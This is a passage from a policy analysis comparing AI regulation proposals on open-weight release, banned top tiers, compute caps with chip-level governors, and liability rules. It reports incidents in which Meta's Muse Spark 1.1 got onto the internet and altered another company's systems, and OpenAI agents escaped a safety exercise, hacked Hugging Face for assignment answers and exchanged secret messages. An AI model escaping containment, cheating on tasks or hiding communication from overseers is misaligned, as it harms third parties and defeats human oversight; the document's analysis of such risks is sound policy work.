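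No agreed standard exists for deciding whether to publish the weights of high-tier models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, finds large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries. It recommends several degrees of openness, chosen according to the safety a developer has demonstrated.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

An open model would do better on two of the failed criteria if its safeguards were hard to remove. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had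 withstood, and the filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities.

That is real progress, but retraining a model this small on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or $7 of chip time at full speed. A determined attacker could afford far more, though finding enough relevant text might be harder. The filtered models could still use dangerous information added to the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that helps programmers find flaws in their own code can help attackers find the same flaws.

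A regulator can also test the most dangerous version of a model before its developer publishes it. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 on its open model gpt-oss. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than the company's closed o3 model. It might have slightly exceeded what other open models could do in biology. RAAIA could require the same test from every applicant that wants to publish. The Future of Life Institute has similarly recommended that the US Senate require thorough testing of advanced open models in secure environments.

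### What the other drafts imply for open release

Gladstone AI's plan was the strictest. Its example rules treat a leak of weights from the third tier, which starts at 10^24 FLOP, as irreversible and a possible threat to national security. Developers would have to protect those weights, so they could not publish them. Time magazine reported that the plan also urged authorities to consider making it illegal to publish the weights of powerful models, with jail as a possible penalty. In their summary, Harris and colleagues describe the AI supply chain as "especially prone to proliferation", particularly where models are open.

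At that threshold, an American company could not have published a model like DeepSeek's R1. Mowshowitz wanted the third tier to start higher, and thought a leak of GPT-3.5, which falls in that tier, would do little harm. That threshold was only an example, but Gladstone would have ruled out open release above whatever threshold regulators chose.

ControlAI's brief doesn't mention open weights, but its rules would be hard to reconcile with them. In the British edition, an applicant for a training license must present procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk, but no such procedure works on copies that belong to other people. The regulator could also delete an offender's AI systems, but only after finding them. A hobbyist who retrained a published model at home could easily ignore the application license without the regulator knowing. Below 10^25 FLOP, a company could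 publish a model without a license as long as the model broke none of the prohibitions.

Aguirre would not exempt open models from safety criteria, and he would require regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can. He is nearly as strict about closed models, which he expects to spread too unless their developers can show that they will stay secure. This is fair, because a single theft may be enough to make a badly guarded closed model openly available.

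Publication could also raise a model's tier, because Aguirre's test for autonomy includes what someone could easily make the system do. A company can restrict the tools that its closed model uses, but it cannot control what people attach to published weights. Publication would therefore move a general and intelligent model from RT-2 to RT-3, where it needs a kill switch that nobody can remove. Anyone with the weights can run them on software without the switch, so in practice Aguirre's scheme bans open release in RT-3.

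### The case for open weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can measure what happens inside it, retrain it, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same system years later, none of which they can do through a company's website. The Center for Democracy & Technology made this case to the NTIA (CDT, 2024) and compared open models with open-source software, which runs most of the web. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can find a fault by reading source code, and nobody can do that with billions of weights. But outside researchers can still find faults by experiment, including some that the developer missed or preferred not to publicize.

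Open models also weaken a few large companies' control over the market. The NTIA found in 2024 that they bring less wealthy groups into AI research, and they let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a Mozilla study that found Chinese open models drastically cheaper to use than the leading American ones.

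A business that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise prices or change the model overnight. The events of June 2026 strengthen this argument. A government that can withdraw a dangerous model can also take a useful one from customers who have done nothing wrong, and RAAIA would give officials much of that power.

Aguirre doubts that open weights do much against concentrated power. He points out that free operating systems have existed for decades while Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate, and he would rather have publicly owned or nonprofit AI developers. Linux, a free operating system, runs most of the world's servers, which weakens his example. Still, publicly owned AI could spread some of the benefits without giving everyone the weights.

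The American government decided against restrictions in 2024. The NTIA recommended collecting evidence, comparing it with set thresholds, and acting only if the risks became large enough. It wanted officials to track, among other things, the gap between open and closed models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days between each open model's release and the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on an index of general ability.

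| Open model | Developer's country | Days behind when published |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The gap grows again after each release, until a better open model comes out. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The true gap is probably larger, because companies have closed models that they haven't released. It is also larger for some dangerous skills. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Like Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 is Chinese.

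These figures support the strongest practical objection to a ban: American law doesn't bind foreign publishers. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, Kimi, a Chinese open model with a higher score, had been available for 27 days. If an American agency had refused Ergo a permit, people who wanted a capable open model would have used Kimi. The refusal would have hurt Amazon and its customers and protected almost nobody, unless Ergo had some dangerous skill that Kimi lacked. RAAIA's deployment criteria don't include a comparison with models that are already public, and adding one would prevent refusals of this kind.

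The objection will also get stronger as training gets cheaper. MIRI (2024), which shares most of the drafters' fears, told the NTIA that a wide variety of developers would become able to train and share models as capable as the closed models of the day, some for business reasons and others on principle.

### Replies from supporters of restrictions

Delaying the release of model weights can be worthwhile even if the delay lasts only a few months. If closed models can find a new kind of software flaw six months before open models can, software companies can use the closed models to fix their products first. A licensing law could allow open release once closed models with the same abilities had been in use for a set period without serious harm. The case for a short delay is much weaker in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take years.

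Supporters also argue that a ban could be enforced. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law.

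He is largely right about the biggest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs the memory of about 13 H100s, so most users would have to rent hardware. But at $2 per chip-hour, that costs only $26 an hour, and a private server of that size would be well below ControlAI's threshold for a compute license. Smaller models can run on a good desktop computer, so a ban on hosting would do little to stop their use once copies had spread.

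MacCarthy's answer on guardrails is less convincing. He says people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, so being removable is no reason to leave safeguards out. But a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect what customers are doing and cut off their access.

MacCarthy has a better argument for testing open models before release. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. More people will have that version, so it would make no sense to test it less. Yet the Trump administration's voluntary review apparently excludes open models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

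Mowshowitz replies that no compromise is possible, because open-weight advocates want anyone to be able to do anything with a model and the bill exists to prevent that. He has asked them for a plan that would achieve the bill's aims without restricting publication, and says nobody has offered one. He also warns that letting dangerous weights spread would lead to more intrusive regulation later, because a government that could no longer control a few developers would have to watch every device able to run their models.

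To reach publishers outside American jurisdiction, MacCarthy would require all models, foreign or American, open or closed, to pass safety tests before entering the US market, and would use this requirement as leverage in talks with China. The leverage could be small, because a company that gives its weights away may not lose much without American customers. China's government has more power over Moonshot and DeepSeek than any American agency does. Without its help, a US ban on open release would be effective only until the next Chinese model caught up.

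## The top tier, where development is banned

Under a permit system, a developer with good enough evidence may go ahead. The advocates believe that no evidence available today would justify building certain AI systems, so three of their schemes include a point beyond which nobody can get a permit. RAAIA requires an agency to identify that point, ControlAI lists forbidden abilities and activities, and Aguirre sets a compute limit. These choices determine what a prosecutor would have to prove and whether a developer can tell in advance that a system is banned.

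### RAAIA's undefined tier

RAAIA leaves its "extremely high-concern" tier to the new agency, with 12 months for the definition and 30 for the deployment rules. According to Mowshowitz, the agency would have to take five questions into account:

- whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe
- whether its developers have a mathematical proof that it is reliably aligned
- whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction
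- whether it is inherently unable to replicate by itself
- whether it is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security

Mowshowitz answers no to all five. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will do what its developers intend. He allows that this might change with a new architecture or through the work of David Dalrymple, a researcher who is seeking such guarantees. A yes on the last three questions would mean that the system lacks the dangerous abilities and the agency has put it in the wrong tier. A system that belongs in the tier therefore can't pass, and he reads the clause as a formal way of telling developers to stop until the science improves.

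His reading assumes an agency that takes the list seriously. The bill treats these questions as considerations rather than requirements, so an administrator who favored the industry could write lenient rules. "Inherently unable" is also a strict standard that even a chemistry textbook would fail. It makes sense for a tier that contains a few extraordinarily powerful systems, but in a broad tier it would ban ordinary assistants. Mowshowitz wanted at least a provisional definition, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly left the same gap in their own safety frameworks.

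For 18 months the tier would have a definition but no deployment rules. During that period, the agency could refuse every application or judge applications by the ordinary high-concern criteria. Meanwhile, if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would be about 56 times bigger 30 months after the bill passed. The clause, as Mowshowitz describes it, also covers only deployment, so a company with the ordinary permits for training and holding weights might be able to build such a system legally but not release it.

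RAAIA makes it a felony to train a model after the agency has refused a permit. This would be fairly easy to prosecute, because prosecutors would have to prove the refusal and the training, not that the system was extremely dangerous. The refusal would also give the developer fair warning. But until the agency writes its definition, a company planning a model two years ahead can't know whether it will be refused a permit.

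### ControlAI's four prohibitions

ControlAI's prohibitions apply to models of any size. The table applies the questions of proof and warning to the British edition.

| Prohibition | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Whether the developer can tell in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | The system surpasses people at "general tasks", which the brief doesn't list | Not reliably, because many abilities appear only during training |
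| Systems without a safety case | The developer had no robust argument that the system wouldn't use its dangerous abilities | Yes, if the regulator has explained what counts as robust |
| Escape | The system could leave its intended environment, or had outside access that the regulator considers unsafe | Only partly, because the tests come after training |
| AI improving AI | One AI system improved or developed another | Yes, because the developer chooses how to use its systems |

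A company can decide whether to write a safety case and whether to use AI in its research, but it can't decide exactly what a training run will produce. *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with ControlAI's founder, discusses how nobody can precisely predict what future AI will be able to do. That is a good reason to fear the next large training run, but it makes a criminal ban on abilities awkward, because even an honest developer can't predict which abilities its model will have. The safety-case rule partly solves this problem, because a developer that can't predict the result can't write a convincing case and so must not start training.

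Under the ban on escape, the regulator could also forbid access to outside networks that the developer had authorized, if it judged the degree or scope of that access unsafe. Any agent that books flights or repairs software needs such access, so its legality would depend on the regulator's judgment. Developers would want that judgment in writing before they built the agent.

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous can arrive late. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of their test environment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that the agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and that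 OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Those messages would make it easy to prove that the agents had escaped. But OpenAI was running a safety exercise, and a law that punished companies for finding a dangerous ability would encourage them to test less. ControlAI's ban needs an exception for properly contained tests, under which companies must report what they find and fix or delete the system.

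### Whether AI may improve AI

Soon after *A Narrow Path* appeared, one reader objected that its fourth prohibition would protect against few dangers that the rest of the plan didn't already address. The reader argued that any version strong enough to be useful would be too unpopular to pass, and preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other three prohibitions and relied more on responding to dangers as they appeared.

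ControlAI replied that the ban applied only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find by mathematical optimization rather than write themselves. It believed this spared most harmless software and made the ban much less burdensome. The reader pointed out that the definition would still cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

Training a neural network is a form of mathematical optimization, so the definition of a found system covers every large language model. It exempts a handwritten program that schedules training runs, but not a language model that helps build the next one, which is what AI companies now find most useful.

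The clause would have banned only a convenience in 2024, but by late 2026 it would slow the whole field. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If so, a rough calculation suggests that taking the AI away would reduce Anthropic's progress to less than 1.5 times the earlier pace, which would be a considerable slowdown but not a stop.

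How much a company would have to give up depends on whether legislators add the exception for supervised work that the clause now lacks.

| Use of AI in a laboratory | ControlAI's clause, read strictly | A clause limited to unsupervised work |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fixes a bug in training software and an engineer checks the change | Banned | Allowed |
| A large model writes the training text for a smaller one | Banned | Depends on how closely people review the text |
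| Agents choose and run experiments, and a researcher reads a weekly summary | Banned | Unclear |
| Agents design and train a successor by themselves | Banned | Banned |

The third row is the hardest, because a company could satisfy a weak supervision rule by having one researcher sign off on the work of a thousand agents. A regulator could instead require that people understand and approve each experiment before it runs. This would slow research down, which supporters of the clause would probably consider an advantage.

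Even real supervision might keep people informed without preventing the superintelligence that ControlAI wants to avoid. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) agree that self-improving AI is dangerous and propose that AI systems and human researchers do AI research together, from the first idea to the experiment. A ban on unsupervised work would allow this, even though one of their aims is to accelerate AI research and they hope it will lead to a form of superintelligence.

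The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suggests a narrower restriction. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could still do so. He says Anthropic does the opposite, by using its top model for such research and trying to stop others from doing the same. Willison thinks the frontier would, by definition, not advance under his rule, but the second-ranked company could use the best model to build a better one and take the lead. The rule would spread power among companies, which he also wants, but they could keep overtaking one another indefinitely.

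Others question whether the danger is as likely as the ban implies. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would, like people, have reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself. He concludes that regulators should put more effort into other risks. His argument applies best to an AI that makes its own decisions. A model that does research because its developer tells it to may never consider whether its successor is a threat, and METR's estimate suggests that models already do much of this research.

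### Aguirre's cap, step by step

Aguirre separates AI development that governments should manage from development they should prevent. Managed systems can have gray areas, but he wants the definition of prohibited development to be as crisp as possible, so his top tier depends only on his compute caps, including a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training. Development in that tier stays banned until an international agreement lifts the caps. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how governments could implement this in four steps.

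First, the White House asks companies, for reasons of national security, to pause any new training run that might exceed the cap. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government also urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.

A request has no legal force, so a prosecutor would have nothing to prove at this stage. The reference to chips is also narrower than it looks. Aguirre notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of advanced AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Extending the request to chips designed in the United States would cover far more chips.

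Within about a year, American rules would replace the request. Companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers would have to build controls into their hardware and software. To keep computing, any large, fast-connected cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which by default would be the company that sold the chips. Operators would report each cluster's total computation to a federal agency.

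Aguirre explains how these controls could work. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of the cluster. It could also run only a set amount of computation before needing new permission, so the governor could switch a model off by withholding that permission.

The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a station sends the chip a message and receives a signed reply within two milliseconds, the round trip is at most 600 kilometers, so the chip must be within 300 kilometers of the station.

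The third stage is an agreement between the United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips. A new international agency would oversee the training and running of AI. Members would impose hardware rules at least as strong as the American ones and restrict exports to countries that did not join. Operators would report to both their own government and the agency.

Finally, the chips would send their usage data directly to both the agency and the operator, so no company or government could secretly change the figures. The agency and its members would then agree on limits, which would become law in each member country.

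Once the limits are law, a prosecutor would have to prove only that total compute exceeded the limit, and much of the evidence would come from the chips. Most of the argument would be over what counts toward the total. Developers could tell when they are approaching the limit more easily than under any other draft. A company planning a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP would know that it is legal and could track the total each day.

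The cap is clear, but it bans models based on their size rather than what they can do. Aguirre says that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and that it probably won't prevent AGI unless governments set it quite low. In a note, he suggests that governments would be wise to also ban intrinsically dangerous kinds of AI, including systems that replicate, improve themselves autonomously or deliberately deceive people. Adding those bans would make his top tier more like ControlAI's list, with some of the same problems of proof.

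Aguirre's plan also lacks a clear rule for existing models. The pause applies to new training runs, but the top tier bans deployment of any model above the cap. This mattered little in March 2025, when no known model was near the cap. If the largest training runs have since passed 10^27 FLOP, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, a company might have to withdraw a product it had trained legally. RAAIA exempts existing systems from its permit requirements, and a bill based on Aguirre's cap would need to specify whether they are exempt from the deployment ban.

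### A treaty with a much lower line

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that is stricter than Aguirre's cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of his cap. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. RAAIA, by contrast, only begins to require registration and monthly tests at 10^24 FLOP.

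The smallest of the three models in the earlier worked example would need approval, and the other two would be illegal. A training run at the lower threshold costs about $5,600 at the price used before, and eight H100s could finish it in two weeks. The approval system would therefore cover university departments and small startups that no other draft would affect.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for such low numbers. First, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they prefer caution because setting the line too high could be catastrophic. Second, they expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable, potentially much more, by the time a treaty takes effect. They note that some models near the frontier were only slightly above the line, putting DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5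 × 10^24.

The treaty would let people keep using existing AI but would stop new models. It would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Compute caps don't restrict research, and these restrictions could slow the algorithmic progress that makes fixed caps go out of date. But they would be much harder to enforce than a cap, because inspectors can count chips but would have to interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

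The problem of proof is also most severe for a ban on publishing research. A paper on making training 20% more efficient could help a hospital build a cheaper diagnostic tool or bring superintelligence closer, and would probably do a little of both. In the United States, such a ban would face the prior-restraint objection more directly than a ban on training would, because a scientific paper is plainly speech.

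The drafters acknowledge that under their plan the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They see some risk that authoritarian governments would benefit, though a smaller one than on the current path, and they admit that the political will for the plan doesn't exist. In November 2025 they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They wanted the halt to come before AI could automate AI research, and METR's estimate suggests that little time remains for that.

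### Whether China would enforce a ban

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held one to red-team *A Narrow Path*, or look for ways it could fail. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) examined each of the proposal's six policies. He found vague definitions, which he tried to correct, and concluded that the policies on AI capabilities were technically unsound. He also thought that countries needed stronger incentives to sign up.

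*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators independent enough to shut down training runs, revoke licenses and even dissolve companies. Another participant argued that China's political system makes such independence unrealistic. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from ministries, local governments and favored companies. A regulator might follow the treaty at first, then overlook occasional underreporting and rigged tests, allowing a laboratory to make substantial progress toward superintelligence.

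Even if the central government meant to comply, local officials might protect a successful AI company, because they gain from growth and prestige. The participant compared this with China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, when officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. That changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.

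A company could also train several models below the compute threshold and merge them into a much more capable one. Aguirre's method of counting would add the parts together, but an inspector would first have to discover that they belonged to the same project. China's reasons to comply could also weaken as it learned to make its own advanced chips, because export controls would no longer threaten it. *A Narrow Path* addresses a country abandoning the treaty only in its second phase, after the system is in place.

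The participant didn't conclude that a treaty with China was hopeless. China's nuclear power regulators belong to party-led ministries, but they work with international inspectors and have a good record. The suggested remedy was to ask for competence and verifiable results instead of independence, and to offer trade, access to chips and a share of the benefits from the start.

This is good advice for the United States too. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only for cause. A treaty that depended on either country's regulator resisting its own government would be fragile. The later draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by letting the United States and China each verify the other's compliance for themselves, including with their intelligence agencies.

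### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on American and British bills to ban superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

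Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than the word suggests. It includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The treaty draft uses the word only for AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

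The word "match" could make the permanent ban very broad. OpenAI's o3 already met Aguirre's similar test for strong intelligence in early 2025, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers o3 and nearly every leading model since. Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer could still get approval for such a model if it stayed below the cap.

The bill would also ban "precursors". Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it lists six. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and the ban on deployment includes a company's internal use.

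Del Schlangen of Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is his weakest point. Laws against possessing nerve gas or an unregistered machine gun also ban things for what they could do, because waiting for the harm would defeat the laws' purpose.

Schlangen's objection about current AI is much stronger. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, the leading companies' products already have two of the banned traits. A company could argue that doubling the pace of research doesn't "greatly" accelerate it, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

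A ban on possession is very different from a pause on development, although the sponsors might reply that they intend the ban because they want to halt advanced AI now. The ban would apply to a hospital that runs a capable model on its own servers and to a student who has downloaded one. The summary says that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that owners might get a chance to fix their systems. If so, the bill should protect them from prosecution while they do it.

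The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the system had one of the traits and that the defendant knew it probably did. This would be easy to prove against a company that advertises its model as an excellent AI researcher. A hospital would have a better defense, though few hospitals would want to rely on it.

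ControlAI's clause is easier to obey because it bans an activity rather than a capability. A company can keep its coding agent away from AI research, but the agent will still be capable of it because coding and AI research require the same skills. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and thinks it could attract Republicans. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A narrower bill could ban the activity, define how much supervision makes it lawful, and leave the owners of existing models alone.

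Cappelletti reported that the original bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill has supporters inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go very well or very badly, and nobody should take that risk. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

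### The case against bans

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026) says he thinks a permanent and unilateral ban goes too far. He is an unusual opponent because he agrees with much of the bill and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency.

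Supporters of bans, too, worry about one country imposing a ban alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The delay could now be shorter, because the best open Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American one in early December 2026, although unreleased American models make the true gap hard to judge. If only the United States and China banned development, a company elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

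The Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban doesn't depend on getting them. Aguirre's pause does, because the government can lift it if other countries refuse to join. This keeps the United States from stopping alone, but a single refusal could end the plan in its first months. Both approaches carry a serious risk, and which is worse depends on whether losing the race to superintelligence is more dangerous than winning it. People who believe nobody can control superintelligence have little reason to care which country builds it.

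Supporters also deny that a race is inevitable. Aguirre points out that governments have chosen not to build armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though he thinks it is probably possible. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, since nobody has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on clones. His argument about hardware is better. One company makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips and another makes the vast majority of the chips, so a few governments could control the supply if they agreed to.

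Opponents ask why people should give up the medicines and scientific discoveries that more powerful AI might bring because of a danger that may never appear. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. But the 10% figure is an opinion, even if many well-informed people share it, whereas nuclear engineers can estimate risks from tests and failure records. The figure can justify caution, but regulators can't use it to decide where a ban should start.

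Aguirre argues against banning only the release of systems that prove dangerous, because once a company has spent a fortune building a powerful system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will try to steal it. The companies have accepted part of this argument. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they could no longer make their systems safe, and one by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment. The companies therefore disagree with the bill's sponsors more about who decides when to stop than about whether they should ever stop.

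Enforcement could require a lot of surveillance. Aguirre says his system would affect only a few large companies at first and could rely on usage data from chips, without access to anyone's models or files. He concedes it would cover smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improved, perhaps even single chips. The treaty's limits on research would be more intrusive from the start.

Marcus's objection to permanence is the easiest to answer. Aguirre's agency could raise the cap if developers offered something like provable guarantees of safety, and the treaty is meant to last only until people can build superintelligence safely. But neither plan specifies a test for whether its condition has been met, so either ban could still become permanent. Congress could instead make the ban expire after five years unless it voted to renew it. Legislators would then have to look at the evidence again,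 but companies could prepare for the expiry date, and the largest could spend those five years building data centers.

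## Liability that rises with the tier

Permits and bans apply before anything goes wrong, while civil liability determines who pays afterward. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Some of the drafts also use liability to make the most dangerous designs unprofitable without outlawing them.

### One accident under four rules

Suppose a large AI developer sells access to a general-purpose model, and a software firm with $10 million in assets uses it to build an agent that maintains computer networks. While looking for a shortcut, the agent breaks into the control system of a chemical plant unconnected to either company. The plant leaks, and its neighbors suffer $200 million in injuries and damage.

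Most American accident law rests on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. An article in Lawfare explains that negligence law already covers frontier AI developers because it applies by default to a vast range of risky activities. The neighbors would have to prove that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused the leak. Suppose the software firm gave the agent far more access than it needed, while the developer ran every reasonable safety test and found nothing. The neighbors would probably win against the firm, which can pay only $10 million, and lose against the developer.

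Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if its testing was excellent. The neighbors must still prove that the model caused the leak and how much they lost. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

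Joint and several liability matters when more than one company is responsible. Suppose a jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to the developer and 70% to the software firm. If each owed only its own share, the developer would pay $60 million, the firm would owe $140 million but could pay only $10 million, and the neighbors would go without the remaining $130 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $200 million from the developer, which can then try to recover the firm's share.

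Punitive damages are meant to punish the wrongdoer and deter others, and they come on top of compensation. To win them, the neighbors would usually have to prove malice or a conscious disregard for safety. If emails showed that the developer's managers had watched the model break into other systems during tests and sold it anyway, a jury might add $400 million.

| Rule | What the neighbors must prove about the developer | Total they collect |
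|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm, which they can't show here | $10 million |
| Strict liability, with each company owing only its share | Its model caused the harm | $70 million |
| Strict liability, joint and several | Its model caused the harm | $200 million |
| The same, plus punitive damages | It also knew of the danger and ignored it | $600 million |

### RAAIA's liability section and what replaced it

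RAAIA uses all four. As Mowshowitz summarizes the section, AI developers owe a duty of care and face strict, joint and several liability, with exceptions for "bona fide error." Courts can award punitive damages, and both victims and the government can sue. A developer can't defend itself by saying that its model was open source, or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment (its pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend). Mowshowitz had little sympathy for developers who failed to foresee misalignment, but he thought the liability rules were about as severe as they could sanely be.

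How severe they are depends on the exception. American debt-collection law has a defense with the same name for collectors who make an unintentional mistake despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. If RAAIA's exception works the same way, the developer in the chemical accident could escape strict liability by showing that it had good testing procedures. The court would again have to decide whether the company had been careful, but the company would have to prove it. The rule on unforeseen misalignment suggests the opposite, so judges would have to decide whether an honest mistake about a model's aims counts as an error. Congress could avoid the dispute by limiting the exception to clerical mistakes.

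The Rhode Island Legislature's *H 5224* (2025) lets a developer avoid strict liability if its model met the standard of care for a person doing the same job, so the defense depends on the model's behavior instead of the developer's. If a model working as a network engineer broke into a chemical plant, the developer would have to pay, because a human engineer who did the same would not meet that standard.

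Liability under RAAIA may not rise with its four tiers. Mowshowitz's summary applies the rules to "AI developers" and mentions no tier. On that reading, the maker of a low-concern chatbot would have no duty to register or test it but could owe the full cost of any accident. This would help with dangerous models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, since their developers could still be sued, but it would also expose a student who released a small model to the same claims as a company with billions of dollars. A clearer bill would apply strict liability from the medium tier upward, and in the low tier only to the major security risks that the act is meant to prevent.

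RAIA appears to be milder. The Center for AI Policy announced that the 2025 bill would fix legal loopholes by "articulating a standard of care" and setting out clear liability frameworks, and did not mention strict liability or punitive damages. A standard of care is a negligence concept, so if the bill relied on it alone, the neighbors would have to show that the developer fell below it. A written standard would make this easier than it is now, when courts have few AI cases to guide them. The bill would also need to specify whether a developer that passed its audit had automatically met the standard, because one lenient auditor could then leave the victims with no compensation.

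### Aguirre's strict liability and its safe harbors

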